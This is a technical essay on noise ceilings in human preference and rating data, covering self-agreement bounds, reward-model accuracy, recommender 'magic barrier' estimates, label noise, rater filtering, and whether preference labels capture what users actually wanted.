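The lower limit holds because q exceeds q² + (1 − q)² by (1 − q)(2q − 1), which is never negative when q is between 0.5 and 1. The difference is zero only when q is 1 or 0.5. The ceiling therefore equals self-agreement when the person always makes the same choice on some pairs and is equally likely to choose either response on the rest.

The upper limit comes from solving the self-agreement formula for q, assuming every pair is equally uncertain. If pairs vary in difficulty, the ceiling is lower for the same r, because the curve of q against self-agreement bends downward and an average of points on it lies below the curve.

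| Self-agreement r | Lowest possible ceiling | Share of coin flips in that case | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| 0.68 | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 20% | 95% |

A person with a self-agreement of 0.80 might be certain about 60 pairs out of 100 and choose at random on the other 40. The best predictor then gets the 60 right and half of the 40, for an accuracy of 80%. If the person instead makes their usual choice 88.7% of the time on every pair, the best predictor's accuracy is 88.7%. With a self-agreement of 0.68, the best predictor's accuracy is between 68% and 80%. The gap between the two limits is widest, at 12.5 points, when self-agreement is 0.625.

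### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the person has to choose, doesn't remember earlier answers, and has the same choice probabilities on both occasions. It also assumes that the predictor is tailored to that particular person. The ceiling on prediction changes if any of these assumptions is false.

Remembered answers inflate r and make the ceiling look too high, and changes of mind do the opposite. Suppose a person is perfectly consistent within each day but changes their mind about 20% of the pairs between Monday and Thursday. Their self-agreement is 0.80, yet a predictor given their Monday preferences could match every Monday label.

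Adding a tie option barely changes the upper limit on accuracy for a predictor that can predict ties (at r = 0.68, it rises from 80% to 81%). But a score that always predicts a winner is wrong on every tie, so its upper limit falls by the share of ties in the labels.

When the order of two responses affects a person's choice, a predictor that knows the order can be more accurate than a score that doesn't. Suppose a person picks A with probability 0.6 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. A predictor that knows the order can be right 65% of the time, averaged over the two orders. A score rates each response on its own, so it can do no better than favoring B every time, which is right 55% of the time. Stable cycles, in which a person consistently prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, also lower the limit for a single score, but not for predictors in general.

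The assumption about knowing the person matters most in practice, because most reward models give a response the same score no matter who is judging it. If half of a crowd always picks A and the other half always picks B, self-agreement is 100%, but a shared score matches only half of the labels. For a shared score, between-rater agreement is the right input to the formula, instead of self-agreement. The algebra is the same, with the crowd's average choice probability in place of the individual's.

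*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for instance, treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound for a model. By the formula, the ceiling for one expert's labels is between 71.4% and 83%.

### A reward model near its limit, or 12 points below it

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly compares its reward model's accuracy with participants' consistency. The model predicted 72.8% of 291 strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% of strong preferences that participants repeated after three days. The model combines 12 features of each pair of responses, including the difference in length, the number of headings and the relevance of the stored facts. Always choosing the response written without stored facts would have scored 55.0%.

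For a self-agreement of 73.9%, the ceiling is between 73.9% and 84.6%. The model is therefore either about one point below its limit or about 12. The difference is large when expressed in terms of what the model has learned. If participants were certain about 48% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, a model scoring 72.8% must have got about 98% of the settled pairs right, and nobody could improve it much. If all the pairs were equally uncertain, the same score means that it matched people's usual choice on about 83% of pairs and missed it on 17%. (This second calculation assumes that the person was no more likely to waver on pairs the model got wrong.)

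The samples are too small to support even this range. The 95% interval for the 73.9% runs from 60% to 84%, so the ceiling could be as low as 60% or as high as 91%. The model's accuracy also has a margin of error of about five points, or more if results cluster by participant.

Ties make the estimate even less certain, because a change to "about the same" seems to have counted as a mismatch. Of the 46 repeated strong preferences, 12 were mismatches. If four of those were ties, excluding them would put self-agreement at 34 of 42, or 81%, and the ceiling between 81% and 89%.

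Applying the formula to strong preferences is also a problem, because the researchers selected pairs by the strength of the same answer that the model had to predict. Suppose a person usually prefers A, says "much better" only when choosing A, and says "slightly better" on days when they waver towards B. Every "much better" label then matches their usual choice, so a perfect predictor would get 100% of them right. The person would still repeat only some of these choices, because they might waver the second time. When pairs are selected this way, 73.9% is still a minimum for the ceiling, but the upper limit of 84.6% no longer holds.

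"Much better" may not have meant the same thing in both samples. The ten people who returned had used it for 46 of the 75 pairs they repeated (61%). In the main data, participants used it for 291 of the 673 pairs on which they picked a winner (43%). Either the ten used the label more freely than other participants or the repeated pairs were unusually clear.

The model was more accurate on pairs where it was more confident. It was right on 83.7% of the more confident half and 88.8% of the most confident quarter, which implies about 62% on the less confident half. People may have chosen almost at random on those less confident pairs, or they may have had firm preferences for reasons that the 12 features don't capture. Asking participants to judge those pairs again would distinguish the two explanations. If they repeated 90% of their choices, the model's predictions could still improve a lot.

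The model's ceiling is probably lower than that of a predictor with information about the person's preferences, because the researchers tested it on participants whose labels it had not been given. It had some stored facts about each participant, but these may not show whether someone likes long answers.

### The limit for ratings

When people rate responses instead of choosing between them, researchers usually measure a score by its correlation with the ratings. A formula published by Charles Spearman in 1904 describes how noise lowers, or attenuates, a correlation:

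observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings).

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines reliability, for tests of AI systems, as the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the things rated; the rest is noise. If a person rates the same responses twice, the correlation between the two sets of ratings equals the reliability, provided their tastes don't change and the noise is drawn independently each time.

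A fixed score gives the same number every time, so its reliability is 1. Even if it matched a person's underlying opinion perfectly, its correlation with one set of their ratings could be no higher than the square root of those ratings' reliability. With a test-retest reliability of 0.64, the limit is 0.80. As with choices, a good score can match a person's ratings better than their own earlier ratings do, because the earlier ratings also contain noise and a perfect score doesn't.

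*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes the reliability of averaged human ratings and treats it as the highest correlation an ideal model could reach. But the paper defines reliability as the share of variance due to the underlying signal, so the limit should be the square root of reliability. If reliability were 0.81, for example, a model could reach a correlation of 0.90. A model that reached 0.85 would appear to exceed a limit of 0.81 when it still had room to improve.

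*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how much the highest possible correlation depends on what a score has to predict. Eighty trained raters each scored 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was only 0.371, so no score could correlate with one rater's marks at more than about 0.61. The average of all 80 raters had a reliability of about 0.98, so a score could correlate with it at up to 0.99. One rater's marks correlate with that average at about 0.60. A model that reached 0.80 would therefore agree with the average better than a typical rater does, but would still be well below the 0.99 limit.

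These figures compare different raters, so the "noise" includes any stable differences in what the raters value. Averaging removes those differences along with the random error. That is reasonable for a language exam, where examiners want a common standard, but less so for preferences, where two people can disagree without either being wrong.

### The magic barrier in movie ratings

Researchers who build recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a movie or a product, ran into this limit decades ago. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries) traces the idea to Hill and colleagues, who built a movie recommender in 1995. They gave the square root of the test-retest correlation as the best that prediction could do, but did not estimate the noise in people's ratings. In 2004, Herlocker and colleagues wondered whether recommenders were approaching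 a "magic barrier" where people's natural variability would prevent much further improvement. Amatriain and colleagues (2009) studied the noise directly by having people rate the same things again.

The magic barrier is usually an error instead of a correlation. Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, describe it as the lowest error to expect from any algorithm, and estimated it by asking users of a commercial movie site about movies they had already rated. The data that Bellogín and colleagues used from this work contain 6,299 second opinions from 306 people, each of whom gave at least 20. They write the estimate as

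barrier = √(average of (first rating − second rating)²).

This formula is too pessimistic if both ratings are equally noisy. The difference between two independent ratings has twice the variance of either one, so the formula gives a barrier √2 times too high. If a person's ratings scatter around their real opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect recommender would have a typical error of 10 points, but the formula would put the barrier at about 14. Halving the average before taking the square root corrects this. Treating self-agreement as a ceiling is the same mistake, because self-agreement and this formula both measure how well one noisy answer predicts another.

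*The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) defines the barrier as the square root of the average variance of each person's repeated ratings, a definition that avoids the problem. Participants rated movie trailers several times. Only 35% gave constant ratings, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

Jasberg and Sizov also point out that the barrier is itself uncertain. If every rating has noise with standard deviation σ, a perfect recommender's error on N ratings varies between rounds with a standard deviation of about σ / √(2N). On a small dataset, a perfect recommender can therefore have a larger measured error than a worse one. They compared three recommenders on each round of ratings, one of them the best possible by construction, and their ranking changed between rounds.

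Similarly, suppose two scores that predict a person's choices disagree on only five pairs in a test. On all five, the better score picks the response the person usually chooses, but the person chooses it only 60% of the time. The better score will then match fewer of the five choices than the other score about 32% of the time. Two scores near the ceiling disagree on few pairs, probably ones where the person's preference is weak, so a small test can't reliably rank them.

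Some people's ratings are easier to predict than others'. Bellogín and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a movie genre or other category. People whose ratings varied less also tended to repeat their ratings more exactly (the correlations reached about −0.46). A recommender trained on everyone's data had a typical error of 20.1 points out of 100 for the half of users whose ratings varied less and 26.3 for the rest.

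They take this as a way to find consistent people without asking anyone to rate twice. But the spread of a person's ratings over all movies, ignoring categories, predicted consistency almost as well (−0.43). Someone who rates nearly every movie between 60 and 70 will have a small spread, small changes when rating a movie again, and small prediction errors, whether or not they have clear tastes.

### What repeated judgments add

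Asking a person about the same pair several times and keeping the majority answer gives a label that is more likely to match their usual choice. The table shows how often the label matches that choice if the answers are independent.

| Probability of the usual choice | One judgment | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% |
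| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% |

When a person makes their usual choice with probability 0.8, taking the majority of three judgments halves the error rate, because the majority is wrong only if the person departs from that choice at least twice. At 0.5 the person has no usual choice, so the majority of five judgments is as random as a single judgment. The top row gives the chance that the label names a particular response. Repeating judgments helps most when preferences are moderately clear and least for close pairs, where single labels are least reliable.

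The value of repeated judgments therefore depends on how a person's inconsistency is spread across pairs. A person with a self-agreement rate of 0.80 might make their usual choice 88.7% of the time on every pair, in which case the ceiling rises from 89% for single labels to 96% for the majority of three. If they are instead certain about 60% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling stays at 80% however many judgments the researcher collects.

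Three judgments per pair are not enough to show which case applies. The only new observation is how often all three answers agree, which happens with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Self-agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so both depend only on p(1 − p). Averaged over pairs, the share of unanimous triples is therefore always 1 − 1.5(1 − r), which is 70% in both cases when r = 0.80. A third judgment makes the estimate of r more precise but does not narrow the gap between the limits on the ceiling.

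With a fourth judgment, the answers can split two against two, which happens with probability 6p²(1 − p)². Because p(1 − p) is squared, the average rate of even splits depends on how unevenly the uncertainty is spread across pairs. With r = 0.80, even splits occur on 6% of pairs if all pairs are equally uncertain, and on 15% if some pairs always get the same answer and the rest are 50/50. Judging a hundred pairs four times each would usually be enough to tell these extremes apart.

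An intermediate result narrows the limits on the ceiling. If 10% of pairs split evenly and r is 0.80, the possible range shrinks from 80–89% to 84.0–87.3%. The calculation still requires independent answers, but people will probably recognize the responses by the fourth time. Ratings can be averaged instead of decided by majority. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging k independent ratings raises reliability from ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, averaging four ratings gives a reliability of 0.8 and raises the highest possible correlation from 0.71 to 0.89.

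### How noise shrinks the gap between two scores

Developers often care less about a score's exact accuracy than about which of two scores is better. Random errors in the test labels don't favor either, but they do make the difference harder to see. Suppose a score matches a person's usual choice on a share a of pairs, and a share f of the labels, chosen at random, are flipped away from the usual choice. The score's measured accuracy is

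a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − 2f)a.

With f = 0.2, a score that matches the usual choice on 80% of pairs will have a measured accuracy of 68%, and one that matches it on 70% will have a measured accuracy of 62%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, and detecting the smaller gap with the same certainty takes nearly three times as many pairs.

Real reversals are concentrated on close pairs rather than spread at random. If the two scores also differ mainly on close pairs, the gap shrinks by more than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, the flipped 20% all come from the 40% of pairs on which the person has no preference. If the scores disagree only on those pairs, there is rightly no gap, because neither score is better at predicting anything the person wants. The gap does not shrink at all if the scores disagree only on pairs where the person is certain.

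### Training on flipped labels

Wu studied noise in the labels used to train a score, rather than in the test labels discussed so far. He took a public dataset of 160,800 pairs and flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. He then trained reward models on the altered data, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels he left unchanged.

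Accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen response scored than the rejected one on average, fell much faster. It halved with 16.3% of the labels flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

Wu presents the falling margin as a loss of signal that accuracy doesn't reveal, but part of the drop is what the usual reward model formula should produce when labels are noisier. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, they favor A 74% of the time. A model with unlimited data would still score A higher, but A's lead would drop from 2.20 to 1.05, the lead that corresponds to 74%. The smaller lead correctly reflects less predictable labels. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so a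 smaller margin does no harm by itself when the score is used only to pick the best response.

With 30% of the labels flipped, however, the model picked a different winner from the uncorrupted model on about 20% of test pairs. This is consistent with a 4.5-point loss of accuracy if roughly 12% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Noise in the test labels also makes the measured loss smaller than the true loss. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of this dataset, and he puts the existing noise at 10% to 15%. If all that disagreement came from random flips at the same rate in both groups, the noise would be nearer 25%. By the formula for measured accuracy, test-label noise of 10% to 25% would turn a true loss of about 6 to 9 points into the 4.5 he observed.

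Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as he flipped more labels and vanished at 50%, which was inevitable because labels flipped at that rate contain no information about preferences. The decline before 50% is more informative, but it measures how far the models departed from the uncorrupted one, which was also trained on noisy labels, and no person judged the picks. The corrupted models also gave higher scores to their own picks as the number of candidates grew, but this would happen with any score, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of 8.

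Which labels he flipped mattered more than how many. When he flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's choices differed from the uncorrupted model's on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when he flipped half of all labels at random. When he flipped the 30% with the largest margins, the choices differed on only 23%. He suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, and concludes that inconsistency concentrated on those pairs is especially harmful.

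That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person who wavers on close pairs would flip only about half of those labels, and the other half would balance them out. Flipping all of them teaches the model a firm preference in the wrong direction. To imitate a wavering judge, Wu would have had to assign the labels on close pairs at random.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Repeating judgments is expensive, so researchers may prefer to filter noise out of the judgments they already have. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) reviews many ways to do this for movie and product ratings, and similar filters exist for preference data. Filtering can raise both the ceiling on accuracy and a model's measured accuracy, but it can also change whose preferences the data describe.

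Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure and found that the more consistent half rated requests an average of 13.2 points more harmful on a 0-to-100 scale. According to the paper, dropping the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, with 50 as the cutoff between harmful and not harmful.

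The appendix gives different numbers. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, verdicts flipped for 17 requests with only consistent raters and for 11 with only inconsistent ones. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They add up to 28, which would be close to 18.6% of a set of 150 requests. If the 18.6% is that sum, dropping inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for only about 11% of requests. Dropping half of the raters at random would also flip some verdicts near the cutoff.

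A larger problem is that the filter measures how similarly a person rates different requests, not whether they repeat their judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of requests that the same person had rated. Somebody who rates every request about self-harm at 95 therefore counts as highly consistent, while somebody who gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a question about warning signs counts as inconsistent, although they might give the same ratings a month later.

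Judging by topic could explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. A person who judges this way will tend to rate harmless questions on an alarming topic as harmful, while a person who reads the details will rate some of them as harmless. Removing raters who read the details would make the labels worse. The results don't establish that unstable judges are more lenient, and the researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting by their measure improves reward models.

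### Keeping only the clear cases

Removing uncertain pairs raises the ceiling more predictably. In the earlier example, a person has a clear favorite on 50 of 100 pairs and picks at random on the rest. A perfect predictor matches 75% of all their labels, and the same predictor matches 83% of the "much better" ones, because two thirds of those come from clear pairs.

The 72.8% accuracy in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is of this kind. It covers 291 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, or about 35%. Keeping only these pairs is defensible if the aim is to learn from the labels most likely to reflect a preference, but the result doesn't show how well the model would do on a typical pair. A developer who uses a score to choose between several good responses especially needs it to work on close pairs.

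Selecting pairs by how many people agree can even produce a ceiling well above chance when people have almost no shared preference. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) studied people's choices between recordings of synthetic speech. It defines the human ceiling as the share of listeners who agree with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. For recordings from four commercial systems, the ceiling was 76.4%. Yet when the researchers split the 15 listeners for each pair into two random groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

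Listeners who chose at random could produce both numbers. If 15 people choose at random and the researcher keeps only the pairs where at least 11 agree (an assumed cut-off for this example), an average of 76% will side with the majority. A 76% ceiling calculated this way could therefore arise even if nobody can tell the recordings apart. The paper also scores its automatic measures on all pairs with a majority, including narrow ones, so a measure could fall well short of 76.4% and still be as good as possible.

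## Whether this limits the measurement of what users wanted

If a person prefers response A on Monday and B on Thursday, it is tempting to conclude that no score could say which one served them better. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers check an intent-based score against people's preference judgments.
2. People change some of those judgments when they judge again.
3. No score can match single judgments more often than the noise ceiling allows.
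4. A preference judgment reports what the user wanted.

Therefore, no score can measure how well responses serve users' intent beyond that ceiling.

The first three premises are sound, but they only limit how often a score and a label can agree. Only premise 4 mentions intent, and the argument works only if people's judgments always match what they wanted. Under that assumption, someone who chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday really wanted A on Monday and B on Thursday, so a score that always favors A is wrong about Thursday.

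Some people change their choice when they judge the same responses again because they misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Suppose a person always wants A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time. A score that always favors A would match only 80% of their labels, even though it would be right about what they wanted every time.

A researcher who knew the error rate could correct for it. If 20% of labels are random errors, a score that is right about intent on 90% of pairs will match 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the researcher could work back from 74% to 90%. The researcher can find the error rate from repeated judgments only if the person's usual choice is the one they wanted, which isn't always true.

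### Four users

A traveler asks about Saturday's trains and always prefers the reply with the neater table, even when it gives the wrong departure time. They want to catch a train, so their intent is definite, and a correct score would favor the reply with the right time. Suppose they judge 100 pairs in which only one reply has the right time, and that reply has the neater table in 80 of them.

| What the score favors | Matches the traveler's choices | Picks the right departure time |
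|---|---|---|
| The neater reply | 100% | 80% |
| The right departure time | 80% | 100% |

The traveler makes the same judgments every time, so the noise ceiling is 100%. The labels still put the two scores in the wrong order, and repeating the judgments wouldn't correct that.

People find errors hard to spot. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants gave correct chatbot responses an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random correct response would outscore a random incorrect one only about 55% of the time. When participants learned whether the responses were correct, their trust rose by 0.45 points for correct ones and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones, so they evidently cared about accuracy.

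*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a few similar cases in real conversations. In a sample of 50, twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained errors. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most errors. Another user dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. That case is less clear than the traveler's, because the user might have kept the same preference after a fact-check.

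A programmer who wants a bug fixed has an equally definite goal but may be unable to tell which of two long patches works by reading them. If they pick the working patch 60% of the time, a score based on the right tests could identify it every time and still match only 60% of their labels. Collecting more labels would help if the programmer's mistakes were random, because most labels would favor the working patch, but would make things worse if the programmer tended to pick whichever patch had more comments.

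Some coding errors are easy to miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that should delete inactive accounts. Without its final condition, the command deletes every account, but the explanation around it still reads naturally. Some preference studies don't ask about such errors. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared coding responses on behalf of a described user and were told not to judge correctness, so their labels can show which explanation they thought would suit that user but not which code works.

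The third user wavers between two poems for a friend's birthday. They like both, choose differently on different days, and have no further fact to report. They want a poem, but there is no answer to which of these two they want more. A correct score would call a tie or give each poem a probability of 0.5. It would match only half of the person's forced choices, but it wouldn't be missing anything about what they wanted. If they leaned toward one poem and chose it 70% of the time, the correct probability would be 0.7. (If they can't rank the poems at all, equal scores are slightly misleading.)

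*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that going back and forth at least twice between two responses was more common among annotators who disagreed with each other (p = 0.002), while rereading was more common among those who agreed. The paper interprets the back-and-forth as indecision, though a programmer might also go back and forth when looking for a bug.

The fourth user asks for a cheap weekend itinerary, reads the first reply, and realizes they would rather have a quiet one. Their intent is definite both before and after, but it has changed. If they compare a cheap itinerary with a quiet one at both times, they will reverse their choice and be right each time. A correct score must therefore be based on the user's current aim, favoring the cheap itinerary before the change and the quiet one after it. A score based only on the original request can't reflect the change.

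*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a similar change, called criteria drift, among developers who wrote criteria for grading model outputs. They refined the criteria as they read the outputs, so the paper suggests having people reconsider their earlier grades afterwards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions how much of this drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Researchers could test this by giving different first replies to people with the same aim. If people's later aims depended on which reply they saw, the replies helped form those aims. Judging the first reply by the later aim would then reward it for persuading people to want what it offered.

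### Beating the agreement between people

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest agreement a score could reach. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) takes the average kappa between experts, 0.724, as the "appropriate ceiling" for a language model judge. The judge's kappa was 0.48, which the paper describes as 67% of human agreement. But the judge's kappa measures its agreement with the majority of the human votes, while the 0.724 measures how well one expert agrees with another. A judge can agree with a majority more closely than two experts agree with each other.

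*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake. Two clinically trained raters looked for signs that a chatbot had endorsed a distressed person's interpretation of events. Their kappa with each other was 0.40, while two language models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' average. Chi and colleagues point out that averaging removes some of each rater's individual variation, so the models hadn't necessarily outperformed the experts.

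A model can also match individual annotators' labels more often than annotators match each other's. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. When neither side called a tie, two language model judges matched the annotators' choices 76.3% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% between annotators. At 65.1% agreement, the formula from the previous section gives a ceiling of at most 77.5% for a shared score. The judges therefore look close to the limit, although the two agreement rates cover different subsets of the data. However, the judges were predicting annotators' guesses about users, and the annotators had instructions to ignore whether the system had completed the task.

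A score can also match what users wanted better than the human labels used to test it. The labels alone can't show this, because every disagreement with them counts as an error in the score. Running the programmer's two patches would show whether the score or the label was right.

### Reliability and validity

Reliable judgments are valid only if they measure what they are supposed to. The traveler's judgments are perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of which reply has the right train time.

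Random errors in a person's ratings limit how closely those ratings can correlate with what the person wanted. A score can correlate much more closely with what they wanted because it doesn't have to contain the same errors.

Suppose a researcher averages enough ratings to remove the random error. Let a be the correlation between the score and these averaged ratings, and b the correlation between the averaged ratings and what the person wanted. The correlation between the score and what the person wanted must then lie within

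ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a score's correlation with the averaged ratings is a = 0.9, and the ratings' correlation with what the person wanted is b = 0.7, then the score's correlation with what the person wanted could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.94. A score that reproduced the averaged ratings exactly would have a correlation of 0.7 with what the person wanted. A perfect measure of what they wanted would also have a correlation of only 0.7 with the ratings, so it would look worse than the score that copied them. Estimating b requires evidence about intent other than repeated ratings.

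Language models used as judges can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models over 541,000 judgments and found that high test-retest reliability often masked severe position bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges ignored irrelevant changes and how strongly they responded to relevant ones. A judge can do well on the first measure by hardly reacting to anything, and at one matched setting the judges scored 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second.

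It is harder to tell whether people are judging style or substance. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes between model responses on a French site. One standard deviation more bold text went with 20.3% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% higher odds among the highest-rated. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers also had higher ratings overall (a correlation of 0.60). Formatting may have swayed the voters, or better models may have organized their answers more clearly. The paper concludes that the votes can't separate the two explanations, and repeating the votes wouldn't either.

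### Single choices and averages

The noise ceiling limits how accurately single judgments can be predicted, but developers often want to know which of two models is better on average. Suppose model X serves the user better on 60% of requests, and judges make random errors, picking the worse response 30% of the time. X will win 54% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With 2,500 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about two points, which is small enough to show that X is better even with 30% of the labels wrong.

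*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of unpredictable individual choices producing stable averages. The researchers inserted the same advertisement before a model's answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. Twelve annotators compared these versions for 258 conversations, with and without a label marking the ad as sponsored. Annotators could call a tie, and the researchers kept ties because indifference is meaningful when only the ad's position changes.

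From these choices, Ai and colleagues estimated each of the four positions' share of preference, with the shares summing to 1. To test stability, they split the conversations into random halves, estimated the shares in each half, and correlated the two sets. They repeated this 100 times and used the Spearman–Brown formula to correct for each half containing only half the data. Split-half reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsored label and 0.966 without it. Yet across six questions, including overall preference, the most accurate model correctly predicted only 50.5% of individual judgments with the sponsored label and 55.8% without it.

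These results are compatible. Without the sponsored label, the late position had a share of 0.352 and the end position 0.281, so late would beat end about 56% of the time, excluding ties. More conversations would make this estimate more precise, but a predictor that knew only the positions would still get only about 56% of those choices right.

Ai and colleagues say that their reliability figures "do not define a human performance ceiling". The figures describe only four averages. The position before the answer was clearly unpopular (a share of 0.132 without the label), which helps the two halves correlate even if the other positions sometimes change order. The same twelve people could also contribute to both halves, so the test doesn't show that a new group would have the same preferences.

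High reliability also doesn't show which question captures what users wanted. When the ad had no label, annotators preferred the late position overall but said they would be more likely to click an ad at the end. The average ratings were very reliable for both questions, at 0.966 for overall preference and 0.957 for clicking.

Averaging removes random errors but keeps the ones people share. If 10,000 travelers all prefer the neater table, the average will be precise but still wrong about the train times. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should establish whether judgments measure preferences before deciding how to combine them.

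### Whose request it was

A judgment is more likely to reflect what the user wanted if the user made it. Anyone else has to guess the user's aim, as the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT did. These guesses can be wrong even when they are perfectly consistent, and the noise ceiling for such labels limits how accurately the guesses can be predicted.

The best comparison comes from search engines. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had typed for their own purposes. In each experiment, they assigned a query to its owner and five randomly chosen assessors. Each person saw two sets of ten results and picked the set they would prefer if they had issued the query. Nobody was told which queries were their own, though owners could recognize them.

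In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease made one set of results worse on average. One method was to drop a word, so that a search for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" returned results for "Chase Freedom double warranty". In all five, owners preferred the better set more strongly than strangers did. Owners also did better in the first experiment, where both sets differed from Google's original results in every position after the first, which suggests that they weren't just remembering those results.

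A sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Strangers judged it fairly negatively, while owners were about neutral, which was closer to how the change performed with live users. This is only one case, but the difference is informative because both groups used the same instructions and interface.

Chouldechova and Mease describe an earlier study by Voorhees, which found that comparisons between search systems didn't change substantially when people who hadn't written the topics judged relevance. These judges may misjudge many individual results without favoring either system.

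Guessing what a user wanted may be harder when the request is emotional. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their posts with labels from human annotators and language models. Agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45 for both groups. Emotions aren't preferences, but an annotator who misreads a writer's feelings may also misjudge what reply the writer hoped for.

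People can be imperfect judges of responses to their own requests. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged responses to their own queries inconsistently. The traveler also made their own request and knows exactly what they want, but can't tell which timetable is right.

### Checks that don't rest on preference

The simplest check is to record a person's goal before they see any responses, so they can't invent it afterward to justify a choice. If the traveler writes "arrive before ten on Saturday", a researcher can compare each response with the timetable.

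Such goals are often incomplete. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The user may have wanted a vegan recipe all along, or may have thought of it only after seeing the first one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out comments like this because they wanted feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, but a researcher measuring what this particular user wanted would need those comments as evidence.

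Task outcomes can show whether a response worked, but that may have little to do with whether people liked it. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), objective performance didn't strongly predict which AI collaborator people preferred. Those preferences aren't necessarily mistaken, because people may also want a partner who is considerate or lets them lead. An outcome is a good check on intent only if it measures what the person was trying to achieve. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) gives the example of a student who receives the correct answer immediately, which saves time but can defeat the purpose of learning.

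Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a language model judging overall preference would favor the more successful response. They had models revise flawed responses with and without user feedback, then selected cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem. For errors the researchers had planted, the judge preferred the fixed response in 54.6% of 205 cases when the larger of two models made the revisions, and in 80.9% of 574 cases when the smaller one did.

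On real conversations, the rates were only 34% and 54%, but these are weaker evidence. The language model that compared the responses also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and those decisions agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The model could also call a tie, so when it didn't choose the fixed response, it hadn't always chosen the broken one. These figures show that an overall verdict can miss a fix, but not how often people would miss it.

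Experts can check things that users can't, but their judgments may not measure what users wanted. Chi and colleagues had 94 adults judge chatbot replies to other people's posts about distressing situations. The participants' majority vote detected 18 of the 30 instances where both clinically trained raters had found that a reply endorsed the poster's interpretation (60%, 95% interval 42 to 75%). Participants also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although friend-style replies endorsed posters' interpretations more often in the larger study.

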